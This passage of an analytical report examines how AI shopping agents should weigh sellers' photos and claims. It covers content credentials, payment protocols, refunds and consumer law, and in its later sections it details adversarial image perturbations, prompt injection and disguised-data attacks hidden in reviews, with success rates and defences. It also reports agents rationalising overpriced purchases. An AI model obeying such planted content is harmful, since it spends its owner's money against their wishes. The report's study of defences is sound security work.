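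Discounting in proportion to motive doesn't solve this on its own, because $1,450 is already a fair price for an unproven car. Accepting proof that costs less than $300 would help, because owners of apples could then sell at a profit again. An agent that demands more certainty than the purchase needs may lose this middle part of the market.

Newcomers and small sellers have the most trouble meeting strict demands because they have no record to point to. According to *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001), people can still cooperate widely where new identities are easy to get, through a convention that newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established members. In the experiment reported in *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006), an established dealer sold matched lots of vintage postcards under his usual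 name and under new identities. Buyers were willing to pay more when he used his usual name, by 8.1% of the selling price.

A new seller can survive an 8% discount while building a record, but not if agents refuse every seller who lacks a record. Some new sellers earn trust in other ways. *Charity as a substitute for reputation* (Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus, 2011) found that eBay buyers responded well to listings that included a charitable donation, and that most of the benefit went to sellers without long histories.

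### Dishonest sellers can imitate what earns trust

Critics of discounting reply that once agents reward a type of evidence, dishonest sellers will learn to supply it. If 30% of them could fake the live video instead of 6%, the video's likelihood ratio would fall from 10 to 2, and it would raise the probability that the camera is as described only to 89%. If 60% could fake it, the video would not change the probability at all, and an agent that still assumed 6% would pay up to $880 for cameras worth $760 on average.

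Sellers can also imitate good character. Jin and Kato came across two fraudsters who deliberately built up positive ratings, took payment for a series of cards they never delivered, and abandoned the accounts after more than 20 complaints. Wu and colleagues note that manipulators can get around vigilance by building relationships and appealing to reciprocity. An agent should therefore be slow to infer benevolence from a friendly message and rely more on what the seller stands to gain or lose.

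A seller can also mislead without lying. *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues) gives the example of a drug-company-funded investigator who truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. The formula doesn't fully deal with this kind of strategy, because it assumes the speaker expects a naive listener. A seller who knows that agents discount sales talk might admit a trivial scratch to make the rest of the listing sound candid. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites research suggesting that human listeners fail to guard against speakers who exploit their reasoning in this way.

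Supporters of discounting can answer that an agent can account for imitation by updating its estimates, without changing its method. Once anyone can fake the video, an agent that discounts correctly will ignore it, just as an adversarial reader would. Keeping the estimates up to date is difficult in practice, because one buyer's agent sees only a few purchases and may not learn for months that a sensor was faulty. A marketplace that handles thousands of returns can much more easily notice that fake videos have become common.

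## The case for relying on authentication, platform checks and liability

A marketplace that detects fake videos can also act on them, for instance by closing the seller's account or withholding payment. Supporters of the third position want agents to rely on powers like these. They argue that because an agent often can't tell whether a picture is true, it should instead judge the channel that delivered the picture and the penalty the seller would face if it were false.

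The first two positions concern what an agent should assume about *d*, the share of sellers with scratched sensors who would cheat, while the third concerns how to reduce it. If penalties cut *d* from a third to one in twenty, a photograph showing a clean sensor would raise the probability that the sensor is clean to almost 99% instead of about 92%. The agent gained as much by demanding a new photograph beside a handwritten code, but penalties create no extra work for honest sellers.

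### How content credentials work

Content credentials are signed metadata that records where a media file came from and how it was edited. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include camera makers, software companies and news organisations. A photograph of the used camera would pass through five steps.

1. The seller takes the picture with a phone that supports the standard. The phone calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and stores it in a record with details such as the time and the device.
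2. The phone signs the record with a secret key. A certificate links this key to the phone's manufacturer.
3. If the seller crops the picture in supporting software, the software adds a record of the edit and signs again. An image generator can likewise sign a record stating that AI made the picture.
4. The buyer's agent recalculates the hash, compares it with the signed one, and checks that the certificate comes from a trusted issuer who has not revoked it.
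5. Many websites shrink and re-save pictures on upload, which can discard the record. SoftwareSeni's *C2PA Adoption in 2026* notes that the chain breaks as soon as a platform strips the metadata.

After the fifth step, the agent can't tell an honestly signed photograph from one that never had credentials. The standard partly addresses this with an invisible watermark that points to a stored copy of the record, but this works only if the agent can read the watermark and find the copy.

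A valid credential shows that a particular device or program signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but it cannot show that the goods in the parcel match the picture. Someone selling a scratched sensor could photograph a friend's clean one, copy a signed picture from another listing, or photograph a screen showing a generated image, and the signature would still be valid.

The signing device can fail too. The encyclopedia entry *Content Credentials* describes a flaw in a Nikon camera that let people combine inauthentic images with real photographs and still get a valid signature. Nikon revoked the certificates, but this helps only agents that check for revocation.

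Credentials are more useful when an agent combines them with a request of its own. If the seller must photograph the sensor beside a new code with a phone that signs its pictures, a generated image is no longer enough. The seller would need a clean sensor to photograph or a way to trick the phone.

### How far credentials had spread by late 2026

Camera makers were the first to add support for C2PA content credentials. Leica and Nikon began in 2022, and Sony and Fujifilm followed in 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025). PetaPixel spent two weeks using a browser extension that checks credentials and found it mostly useless because the rollout was so uneven.

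Support is still limited among the devices ordinary sellers use. Fstoppers' *What Is Truth in a Post-Photography World?* reports that Canon's entry-level bodies, Nikon's Z5 and Z30, and Sony's a6000 series don't support the standard. Samsung's Galaxy S25 phone applies credentials mainly to pictures that AI has edited or generated. Fstoppers adds that, as of April 2026, Instagram and X showed viewers no verifiable history for an image, even if the photographer's camera had signed it.

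Makers of image generators have a stronger reason to take part, since EU law now requires them to mark their output. OpenAI already embeds credentials in the images and videos it generates. C2PA runs a conformance programme, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* points to a public register of products that have passed. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July (C2PA, 2026).

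There is much less evidence of adoption by marketplaces. Amazon joined the steering committee in 2024, but membership does not oblige a marketplace to keep the credentials on its sellers' photographs or show them to visiting agents. For now, an agent that penalised unsigned pictures would mostly penalise sellers for their choice of phone and marketplace.

### What payment protocols authenticate

Technology and payment companies have published several protocols for purchases by agents. *Paying to Know* (Ventirozos and Shardlow, 2026), which proposes a market in product facts, distinguishes protocols that move money from those that establish whether a purchase reflects the wishes of the agent's owner.

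| Protocol | What it authenticates | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2 (Google) | The owner's authorisation, and the items and price in the merchant's offer | Buyer, merchant and card issuer |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (OpenAI and Stripe) | Permission to pay a particular merchant up to a set amount | Buyer, against overcharging |
| Trusted Agent Protocol (Visa) | The identity of the agent visiting a shop | Merchant, against malicious bots |
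| x402 (Coinbase) | Payment for a piece of data or a service | Whoever supplies it |

AP2 goes furthest towards recording what the seller promised. In the version Google published in September 2025, the merchant signs the contents of the basket, so it cannot later claim to have offered a different item or price. The owner also signs to approve the contents. If the owner is absent, the agent relies on instructions the owner signed earlier.

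None of the four verifies that product media are accurate. A merchant can falsely describe a camera and still sign an accurate record of the basket containing it. Merchant identity mostly depends on the checks a bank or payment processor makes before accepting a business as a customer, and these don't involve inspecting the stock.

A signed basket can help after a bad purchase because it records what the parties agreed to. It would help more if it included a hash of each photograph in the listing, since the buyer could then prove which pictures the agent had seen.

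### Refunds, warranties and platform checks

A seller's promise can be evidence about a product if it costs the seller more when the product is bad. Suppose a camera with a clean sensor sells for $700 and one with a disclosed scratch sells for $200. A seller who hides the scratch gains $500 if the buyer keeps the camera. Now suppose the seller promises a full refund, and buyers return 80% of the scratched cameras and 5% of the clean ones.

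The dishonest seller still gains $500 on one sale in five, an average of $100 a sale, and gets the camera back in the other four. Copying the promise becomes unprofitable only if each return costs the seller more than $125 in postage, fees or a forfeited deposit. At $125 a return, an honest seller would lose about $6 a sale. A free-returns badge on its own is therefore a weak signal of quality, although the refund protects the buyer's money and reduces how much checking is worthwhile.

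The same test applies to warranties. If a repair costs $300, and 80% of scratched cameras and 5% of clean ones lead to a claim, the warranty costs the dishonest seller $240 on average and the honest one $15. The difference is large, but $240 would not deter a seller who stands to gain $500.

If buyers can enforce only half of the refunds they are owed, the cost per return needed to deter the dishonest seller rises from $125 to $750. An agent should therefore check who holds the money. A refund promise is worth more from a marketplace that keeps the payment until the buyer has tested the camera than from an unknown shop's website.

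A marketplace guarantee that covers every purchase does not help an agent choose between sellers, because it applies equally to good and bad ones. It may still make the whole marketplace more trustworthy if the marketplace recovers refunds from the sellers responsible and removes repeat offenders.

Some laws require marketplaces to identify their sellers, which gives a deceived buyer someone to pursue, although these checks don't test the sellers' photographs. The EU's Digital Services Act requires most online marketplaces to collect a trader's name, address and identification before letting the trader sell to consumers. In the United States, the INFORM Consumers Act requires marketplaces to verify high-volume sellers (those with at least 200 sales and $5,000 in revenue over a year) of new goods. Someone selling one used camera falls outside both laws.

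### Who is liable for a false product image

In the EU, the main rule on misleading advertising to consumers is still the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. It forbids traders from using practices that deceive, or are likely to deceive, the average consumer into a decision they would not otherwise have made. This covers false pictures, however the trader made them, and accurate facts presented deceptively. The trader is liable for violations. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace the directive, notes that the existing rules cover traders outside the EU who target consumers inside it. The directive generally does not cover a private person selling an old camera, because such a seller is not usually a trader.

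The directive predates purchasing agents, so it's unclear whether it covers a false image shown only to an agent. A seller could argue that no consumer saw the image. The buyer could reply that the consumer still paid for the wrong camera because of it. The buyer's reading fits the directive's purpose better, but the directive's wording refers to the consumer's own decision, and an agent may have chosen the camera without asking the consumer.

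The European Commission published its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, lists AI agents acting on people's behalf among the problems the proposal tackles. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open whether it would protect consumers well when agents are involved. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that the Commission could fine traders up to 6% of worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases. The proposal is not yet law and would apply only 12 months after entering into force.

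American federal law has a similar gap, but its rule against unfair practices may offer a way around it. The Federal Trade Commission treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, which suggests a human audience. It can also act against a practice as unfair if it causes consumers substantial harm that they could not reasonably avoid, unless the benefits outweigh the harm. A false image aimed at agents could meet that test even if no person saw it.

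Article 50 of the EU AI Act imposes two duties that affect product images. Providers of image generators must put a machine-readable mark on the output, and businesses that use AI to make a "deep fake" must disclose this to viewers. The EU amended the Act in July through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, both duties took effect on 2 August 2026, but generators already on the market had until 2 December to start marking. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

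The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) classify an AI-generated product image as a "deep fake" if it makes the product look better than it is, regardless of the seller's intentions. Colour correction or a new background is usually acceptable if it doesn't mislead people about the product.

Liability for an unlabelled image falls on the business that used the AI. A shop is not responsible for the label if it hires an advertising agency and has no say in how the agency uses AI. A marketplace that only hosts the image isn't responsible either, though the European Commission encourages platforms to preserve the marks. Private individuals are exempt unless they regularly earn money from the activity. The labelling and marking duties don't cover a stolen but genuine photograph, because AI did not make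 or alter it.

The Act defines a deep fake as content that would falsely appear authentic or truthful "to a person". An image that a website served only to agents would therefore probably need no label, unless the seller could foresee that the agent would show it to its owner. The marking duty also excludes output meant only for other machines, but a general-purpose generator will probably mark the image anyway, since its provider can't know who will see it. The hidden mark may be more useful to an agent than the visible label, which the agent could miss if it reads only the page's code.

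Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 723 has required licensed estate agents, and people acting for them, to disclose digitally altered images in advertisements for property sales. They must put a conspicuous notice on or beside the image and give access to the original. The rule covers changes made with AI or ordinary editing software, such as adding furniture, repainting a wall or removing a power line from the view, but not routine adjustments of lighting or cropping.

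The duty would probably cover an image shown only to a purchasing agent, because it applies to the advertisement whether or not anyone is deceived. With access to the original, the agent can also compare the two pictures and see what the advertiser changed. The law doesn't cover an owner who sells without a licensed agent, and because it applies to sales, it offers little help to a purchasing agent looking for a flat to rent.

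A buyer may have a contract claim even where advertising law doesn't apply. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly all American states have adopted for sales of goods, a description that forms part of the basis of the bargain creates a warranty that the goods will match it. Under the official commentary, a description need not be in words. The rule covers private sellers as well as businesses, and the buyer doesn't have to prove the seller meant to deceive.

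A false image shown only to an agent could still support a claim if it helped define what the agent was buying. It would be hard to prove what the agent saw, though, especially if the website shows people a different page. Before paying, an agent that relies on liability should save the images and text it received.

### Buying facts one at a time

Lawsuits and refunds help after a bad purchase. A June 2026 proposal by Ventirozos and Shardlow would give agents better evidence beforehand by letting them buy verified facts in small payments. A listing would show basic information for free and offer the rest at a price. After buying each fact, the agent would decide whether another was worth the price.

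Their main example is an agent looking for a reliable used hatchback under £9,000. The free listing gives the make, model, mileage, location, photographs and asking price. The agent then proceeds in stages, paying prices the researchers chose for illustration.

| Evidence | Supplier | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the service history | Seller | £0.25 |
| Invoice hashes, diagnostic codes, and tyre and brake measurements | Seller | £1.50 |
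| Checks for theft, unpaid finance, past write-offs and suspicious mileage | Registries, lenders and insurers | A small fee |
| Deposit towards an independent condition report | Inspector | £20 |

If a check reveals unpaid finance, the agent abandons the purchase before paying for the inspection. For a replacement engine belt costing £15 to £35, it would spend only a few pence on checks, such as confirming that the part fits and looking up the supplier's record of returns and disputes.

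This arrangement could help the middle of the market, where a single test can cost more than a seller would gain by proving quality. Sellers can also use the payments to identify serious buyers. Ventirozos and Shardlow suggest that an agent that has spent £3 to £5 on questions about a car is a better prospect than someone who has only clicked on the listing.

However, information an agent has paid for can still be false. The two cheapest items in the example come from the seller, who may have left out a bad invoice, and a hash only shows that a document hasn't changed since the hash was calculated. The registry checks and the inspection are stronger evidence because their suppliers don't profit from the sale of that car. The fees also create a new temptation, because if 1,000 agents bought both of the seller's packs, the seller would collect £1,750 without selling the car, or even owning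 one.

Ventirozos and Shardlow concede several possible abuses. Sellers, reviewers and data vendors could collude, or create fake identities to build reputations. Sellers could withhold unfavourable evidence and use an agent's questions to work out how much its owner would pay. Prompt injection could still hijack the agent. Large companies that can afford to document their claims might also crowd out small honest ones.

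The researchers suggest that reviewers should stake their reputations, so that those who turn out to be wrong lose standing and future income. They have not tested whether this would prevent collusion. They present the whole scheme as a position for others to study, and its effects on competition as hypotheses.

### Sellers beyond the reach of penalties

Authentication and liability work best on sellers who are identifiable, have assets and have a reason to stay in business. Foreign, short-lived and fake sellers often fail to meet at least one of these conditions. A seller who plans to abandon the account, as the two eBay fraudsters described by Jin and Kato did, can offer a warranty at no cost because they won't honour it.

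EU rules formally cover many foreign traders, but a regulator still has to find the trader and collect the fine. A fine based on a percentage of turnover means little to a shop that closes after a month. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would have national authorities set maximum fines of at least €2 million in certain cross-border cases where turnover is unknown, but that would not deter a trader who expects to stay anonymous.

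Safeguards that work on most sellers can make an agent too trusting of the rest. Suppose that half the sellers with scratched sensors are established shops, 5% of which would cheat, and the other half use throwaway accounts, 90% of which would cheat. If 80% of cameras in each group have clean sensors, a clean-sensor photograph raises the probability that the sensor is clean to almost 99% for a shop, but only to about 82% for a throwaway account. An agent that used the average rate of cheating would put both at about 89%, so it would be too wary of the shops and too trusting of the throwaway accounts.

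Supporters can reply that an intermediary can often be held responsible for what the seller does. A marketplace that holds the payment can refund the buyer after the seller disappears, and a card issuer may be able to reverse a charge. These remedies protect buyers better than a fine would, but they give intermediaries more control over who may sell. Long payment delays also hurt honest new sellers who need the money to buy stock.

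It also leaves out purchases that no intermediary guarantees, such as those paid for by bank transfer or cryptocurrency on a shop's own website. Fake-shop detectors may catch some of these sellers. An agent that can't identify the seller or recover the money can't rely on a penalty to deter fraud, so it must judge the seller's evidence itself or buy elsewhere.

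## Can a seller's image or text take over the agent's choice?

Hidden instructions and adversarial perturbations are the strongest reason to treat seller media as hostile, because they can corrupt how an agent evaluates evidence. How much weight this reason deserves depends largely on how often these attacks work and against which agents.

### How tiny changes to a picture add up

A vision-language model works from a long list of numbers, called an internal representation, that an image encoder produces from a picture's pixels. Training places the representations of pictures with similar content close together, so a picture of a ballpoint pen is closer to one of a plastic ruler than to one of a luxury handbag.

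An attacker with a copy of the encoder can calculate how to change each pixel, by an amount too small to notice, so that all the changes push the image's representation towards a chosen region. A picture 300 pixels square holds 270,000 colour values. If changing each value moved the representation one unit towards the target, the total would be 270,000 units. Random noise of the same strength would mostly cancel out, typically moving the representation only about 520 units. Real encoders do not add up their inputs this simply, but the comparison helps explain why models handle grainy photographs yet fail on calculated changes.

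An attacker doesn't always need access to the buyer's model. Many vision-language models use encoders from the CLIP family, which are trained to match pictures with captions, so an image change computed on one model may also work on another.

### Making the expensive item look cheap

In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, Qian and Kang (2026) built an attack called PriceBlind and tested it in 200 simulated shopping scenarios modelled on Amazon, eBay and Taobao. Each scenario had a cheap item ($10 to $50) and an expensive one ($200 to $2,000), and the agent had to buy the cheapest. The attacker acted as the expensive item's seller and could alter only that item's picture, changing each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The correct price remained visible to the agent.

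The perturbation was designed both to make the model more likely to click on the expensive item's position and to move the picture's representation towards the average of 500 pictures of cheap goods, such as notebooks and plastic containers. Perturbations designed to do only one of these worked less than half the time.

| What the seller did | Mobile-Agent-v2 (open model) | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
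|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Added a "Best Deal" label | 32% | 19% | 15% | 13% |
| Added a pop-up | 45% | 22% | 20% | 18% |
| PriceBlind | 82% | 41% | 39% | 35% |

The percentages are the share of scenarios in which the agent chose the expensive item. AppAgent, a second agent built on an open model, chose it in 79%. Random noise raised Mobile-Agent-v2's rate only to 7%. The researchers had access to the internals of the open models but not the three commercial ones, so they computed the perturbation for the commercial models on two open models together and relied on it to transfer. When they used only one open model, the success rate on the commercial models was 9% to 13%.

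Qian and Kang also read the agents' stated reasoning in successful attacks. In 45% of these attacks, the agent acknowledged the high price but justified it, for instance by calling the item a better-value package. In 30% it ignored the price, and in the rest it attributed a neighbouring item's price to the target. These explanations may be rationalisations, but a buyer who reads them might still find them plausible.

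The researchers then tried several defences on Mobile-Agent-v2.

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 96% |
| JPEG compression | 72% | 94% |
| Blurring | 68% | 92% |
| Robust encoder (Robust-CLIP) | 58% | 93% |
| Robust encoder (AdPO) | 53% | 95% |
| Verify the price, then act | 12% | 88% |
| Verify, with Robust-CLIP | 9% | 87% |

Robust encoders are trained so that small pixel changes matter less. Qian and Kang suspect that they fell short because PriceBlind moves a picture towards other natural pictures, rather than towards the strange ones that the training would have covered. With verification, a separate component checks the important constraint, here the price, before the agent may click, so the picture alone can't determine the purchase.

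Verification made the agent less accurate on honest pages. If all mistakes are equally bad and every failed attack leaves a correct purchase, the figures imply that verification reduces total mistakes once about one shopping task in ten contains an attack. It is worthwhile at a lower attack rate if a successful attack would make the agent buy a $500 item instead of a $30 one. Verification also requires evidence that can be checked. A second component can read the price on the page, but nothing there would let it confirm that a used camera's sensor is clean.

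There are several reasons not to apply the 82% figure to a purchasing agent in late 2026. The commercial models all date from 2024. The attacker knew the page layout, whereas a real seller can't be sure which products will appear alongside its own. The commercial models made a single choice from one screenshot, with no chance to notice the price at checkout. In supplementary tests, the attack's success rate fell to 52% against agents that read the page's structure as well as a screenshot, and to 13% against agents that read only the structure. It fell to 45% and 39% on two encoders outside the CLIP family.

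In other supplementary results, the attack still worked 68% of the time under a strict $50 limit, and a request for "the best deal ASAP" raised that to 95%. Each perturbation took about 45 seconds to compute on one high-end graphics processor, so cost would deter few sellers.

### A shop the agent had to browse

*Adversarial attacks against Modern Vision-Language Models* (Paredes La Torre, 2026) reports tests of agents throughout a visit to a staged online shop. The agent received a command such as "buy a sweater", then took screenshots and clicked until it bought something. Each combination of model and attack had 630 trials.

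With no attack, an agent running LLaVA-v1.5-7B bought the right product 90.2% of the time. Two attacks that used the model's own internals cut this to 47.4% and 46.2%. A third attack, computed only on CLIP encoders, cut it to 33.1%. The newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell much less, from 98.3% with no attack to 93.5%, 92.3% and 84.5% under the three attacks.

The paper reports a success rate of 66.9% on LLaVA and 15.5% on Qwen for the strongest attack. These figures count every incorrect purchase, including mistakes the agents would have made without the attack. The attack's own effect is closer to the drop in correct purchases, which was 57 percentage points for LLaVA and 14 for Qwen. The limit on perturbation size was also twice PriceBlind's.

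LLaVA's encoder is a CLIP model, which probably explains why the third attack worked so well on it. Both studies therefore suggest that an agent's vulnerability to these attacks depends heavily on its encoder, and its owner is unlikely to know which encoder it uses. The studies show that a seller's picture can redirect some agents, but neither tested a model from late 2026.

### How text becomes a command

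A language model receives its owner's request and the contents of a web page as one sequence of text. Markers show where each part begins, but only the model's training leads it to follow instructions in the request and treat the page as information.

Sellers can expose an agent to commands in several ways. *Mind the Web* (2025) notes that text in product reviews and comments can reach every type of web agent, while instructions in images can reach agents that read screenshots.

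Microsoft compared hidden commands with ordinary dishonest marketing in its simulated market, using restaurants and building contractors. Against a baseline of honest descriptions, one business at a time tried five tactics:

- false credentials, such as invented awards
- false popularity, such as made-up customer numbers and reviews
- fear, such as warnings of food poisoning at competitors
- a basic injection telling agents to choose this business
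- a strong injection, framed as an emergency, telling agents to avoid the competitors

| Customer's model | Dishonest marketing | Injections |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Some effect from the strong version, with restaurants |
| GPT-4o | Won extra payments | Often won every payment |
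| GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-4B | Won extra payments, especially false credentials and popularity | Often won every payment |
| Qwen3-14B | Too few completed payments to judge | Too few completed payments to judge |

The injections were more effective than plain lies against the weaker models, but the lies also worked. The stronger models seem to resist both better. That is encouraging, although the lies were crude. A restaurant's boast about its awards in capital letters is easier to doubt than an understated false claim about a camera's sensor.

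The agents that resisted manipulation were still not good shoppers. In a separate test, every model favoured the first offer, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it every time in some conditions, so a business could gain more by replying quickly than by using any of the five tactics.

### How often hidden commands work now

Developers have made rapid progress against hidden commands since those tests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a late 2025 benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, one strong attack had a 4.7% chance of getting past Claude Opus 4.5, and 100 attempts raised this to 63%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did worse, with rates as high as 92%. According to VentureBeat, an Anthropic system card from February 2026 lists a 17.8% success rate for a single attempt without safeguards.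 By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Claude Opus 5 did far better a few months later. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios, and that attackers given 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the newer model performed similarly to Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card, but that it is in some cases more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions.

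OpenAI's figures from August are also low but not zero. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives an average success rate of 2.94% to 3.77%, depending on the model, for instructions hidden in web pages, files and other content. When the attacker was the user, the rate for one of these models was about 0.05%. A shopping agent faces the harder case of hidden instructions, because the seller's words are part of the material it has to read.

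These tests differ in attack strength and the number of attempts allowed, so their percentages can't be ranked against each other. A score of zero also doesn't rule out a low success rate. If the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample, a true success rate of 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in 20.

Microsoft's most alarming results on injection are therefore out of date for the best models. They may still describe agents that run on older or smaller models, which cost less to use for searching thousands of listings. Smaller models may be catching up, though. In *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, Pogorelec (2026) reports progress in Claude Haiku 5.5, a model for quick, repetitive work. It is harder to tell whether the results on perturbed pictures still hold, because a model that has learned to ignore commands in text may still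 misread an altered photograph.

### A review that passes for part of the page

In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Seoul National University misled agents without giving them any command. Many browser agents read a simplified summary of each page, which lists the website's labelled buttons alongside visitors' comments. The researchers wrote a product review that imitated this format, so the agent mistook part of the review for a button. When it tried to open more reviews, it clicked "Buy Now" instead.

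The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and an open-source agent called Nanobrowser. Claude in Chrome asked for the user's permission first but didn't specify what it was about to click. Choi says in *Agent Data Injection* that a request to summarise reviews led to an order for a product the user never asked for, and that the attack still worked on Claude Opus 4.8. ChatGPT Atlas resisted the attack because it gives buttons random labels that an attacker can't predict.

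Anyone with an ordinary account, including a seller, can post a review. Choi and colleagues add that someone could use a similar disguise to give a shopping agent made-up price comparisons.

The researchers then compared disguised data with hidden commands on an agent running GPT-5.2, using simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Hidden commands succeeded 0% to 0.7% of the time, whatever the defence, while disguised data succeeded 49.1% of the time with no added defence. An injection filter detected none of the 108 disguised attacks, presumably because they contained nothing that looked like a command.

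| Defence | Disguised data succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random labels on data fields | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Rules limiting the agent's actions | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| Strict tracking of where data came from | 0% | 36.5% |

Even if a recent system card reports that an agent almost never follows hidden commands, the agent can still be easy to mislead about which words came from the shop and which came from a stranger.

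### Why separation stops commands but not lies

Choi and colleagues describe the two attacks in a notation that also helps to explain what their defences leave out. Let *M* be the model, *I* its owner's instructions, *T* the data that the website's own systems produce, and *U* the text that outsiders wrote. The attacker adds *A* to *U*. In simplified form:

hidden command: M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I + A, T, U)

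disguised data: M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I, T + A, U)

The sign ≈ means the model behaves almost identically in the two cases. It treats a hidden command from the seller as part of its instructions, and disguised data from the seller as information the website has verified.

Both attacks rely on the model misplacing *A*, so keeping the categories apart should defeat them. But a lie can work even when the model categorizes it correctly. If a seller writes "sensor flawless" about a scratched sensor, the model can file the words under *U*, as a seller's description, and still believe them. Natural-looking edits that flatter a product and many deceptive page designs also work on an agent that is reading the page as intended.

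One popular defence divides the work between two models. The first reads the listing but can't act, and passes on a few values such as price and condition. The second never sees the listing's text and uses those values to decide what to buy. A command in the listing can't directly trigger a purchase, because the model that reads it can't buy anything. But this doesn't protect against false claims. If a seller falsely described a camera's sensor as flawless, the first model would still pass that on, and the second would still buy the camera.

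Tracking the origin of data goes further, because the agent then knows that the claim about the sensor came from the seller and can apply rules based on that. Some rules are easy to write, such as one that no text in a listing should ever change the delivery address. But a rule that no text in a listing may influence a purchase would stop the agent from shopping at all. Strict tracking completed so few tasks partly because useful work often depends on what outsiders have written, and buying a used camera depends on it even more than most office tasks do.

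A model that is better at resisting commands may still be too trusting in other ways. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's September system card for those models, notes that resistance to injection had improved, but that a relative weakness of Mythos 5.1 was accepting claims of authorisation it couldn't verify.

### Hostile as input, undecided as testimony

The evidence on takeover favours a narrower form of the first position: an agent should assume that any listing may contain an attack, whatever it thinks of the seller. Estimating the seller's motive doesn't help much, because sellers of good cameras can use these attacks too. Penalties don't remove the need for protection either, because a stranger's review can also contain an attack.

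The third position is partly right, because marketplaces can still help. They can screen reviews for text that imitates parts of a page, and supply prices from their own records in a form that a seller's picture can't affect. The agent's developer can randomise labels, require a separate check of the price, and have the agent name the item and the total when it asks for permission to buy. An agent could treat every listing as hostile input and then, once the price and the buttons are secure, discount the seller's claims in proportion to the seller's motive to mislead.

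A supporter of the stricter view could answer that this division assumes the agent reads the picture correctly. If perturbations still work on current models, a photograph may distort the agent's impression of the camera before the agent discounts anything, and no separate check would catch it. The published results can't settle this, because the picture attacks were tested on old models and the recent tests mostly concern text.

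A better test would give current agents from several developers the same offers in five versions: an honest one, and four that add a hidden command, disguised data, a perturbed picture, or a plain false statement. The agents would browse and pay as they do in real shops. Each attacker would get a few hundred attempts but wouldn't know which other products would appear on the page. Researchers would count the bad purchases and the good offers the agents missed, first with simple protections and then with strict ones.

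If simple protections kept the success rates of the three technical attacks close to zero without preventing many good purchases, the risk of takeover would no longer justify distrusting sellers' claims in general. If perturbed pictures still got past those protections, agents would have reason to ignore photographs when ranking offers until someone found a defence that worked.

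## How much does flattering but accurate presentation move agents?

A seller can steer an agent by making an ordinary product look or sound more appealing, without hidden commands or computed perturbations. The seller of the used camera might show it on an oak desk in evening light, beside a cup of coffee. The camera would be the same, and a person looking at the listing would see everything the agent sees.

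### One request to an image editor

*Visual Persuasion* (Cherep et al., 2026) measured how strongly such pictures influence vision-language models. The researchers collected 100 images for each of four tasks: buying a product, finding a house, booking a hotel and hiring a job candidate. An image-editing model, told to keep the product, building, room or person the same, then made more attractive versions. In each trial, a model saw pictures of two different items and chose one. The researchers repeated each trial with the pictures in reverse order so they could set aside choices that depended on the order.

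The simplest edit came from a single request to keep the product the same and make the image more appealing. The researchers also tested three methods of improving the request over many rounds, including their own, which works as a contest.

1. The editor makes two versions of the original picture.
2. A panel of AI judges compares them in both orders and explains its choices. Votes that change with the order don't count.
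3. A language model uses the explanations to write several new editing requests for the losing version.
4. The editor carries out these requests, and the best result becomes the new challenger.
5. The contest ends when the judges are about evenly split, or after 30 rounds.

The contest took 17 rounds on average. A seller can run it without access to any model's internals, unlike an attacker who computes a perturbation.

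Nine models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then chose between the pictures. A picture with no advantage would be chosen half the time. Editing a picture with a single request raised its probability of being chosen by roughly 0.2 to 0.4 over the original. Two of the three optimisation methods often added another 0.1 to 0.3, while the third sometimes added almost nothing. Gemini 3 Flash was the only judge during optimisation, but the edits also swayed the other models.

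The researchers used a language model to summarise what had changed in the winning pictures.

| Task | Edits that recurred |
|---|---|
| Products | Kitchens, gardens or city streets as backgrounds; golden light; plants and laptops as props; people using the product |
| Houses | Twilight skies and lit windows; landscaping; pools and fire pits; removal of power lines and signs |
| Hotels | Indoor trees and green walls; velvet and marble furniture; warm lighting; guests and staff |
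| Job candidates | Business suits; office backgrounds; smiles; closer cropping |

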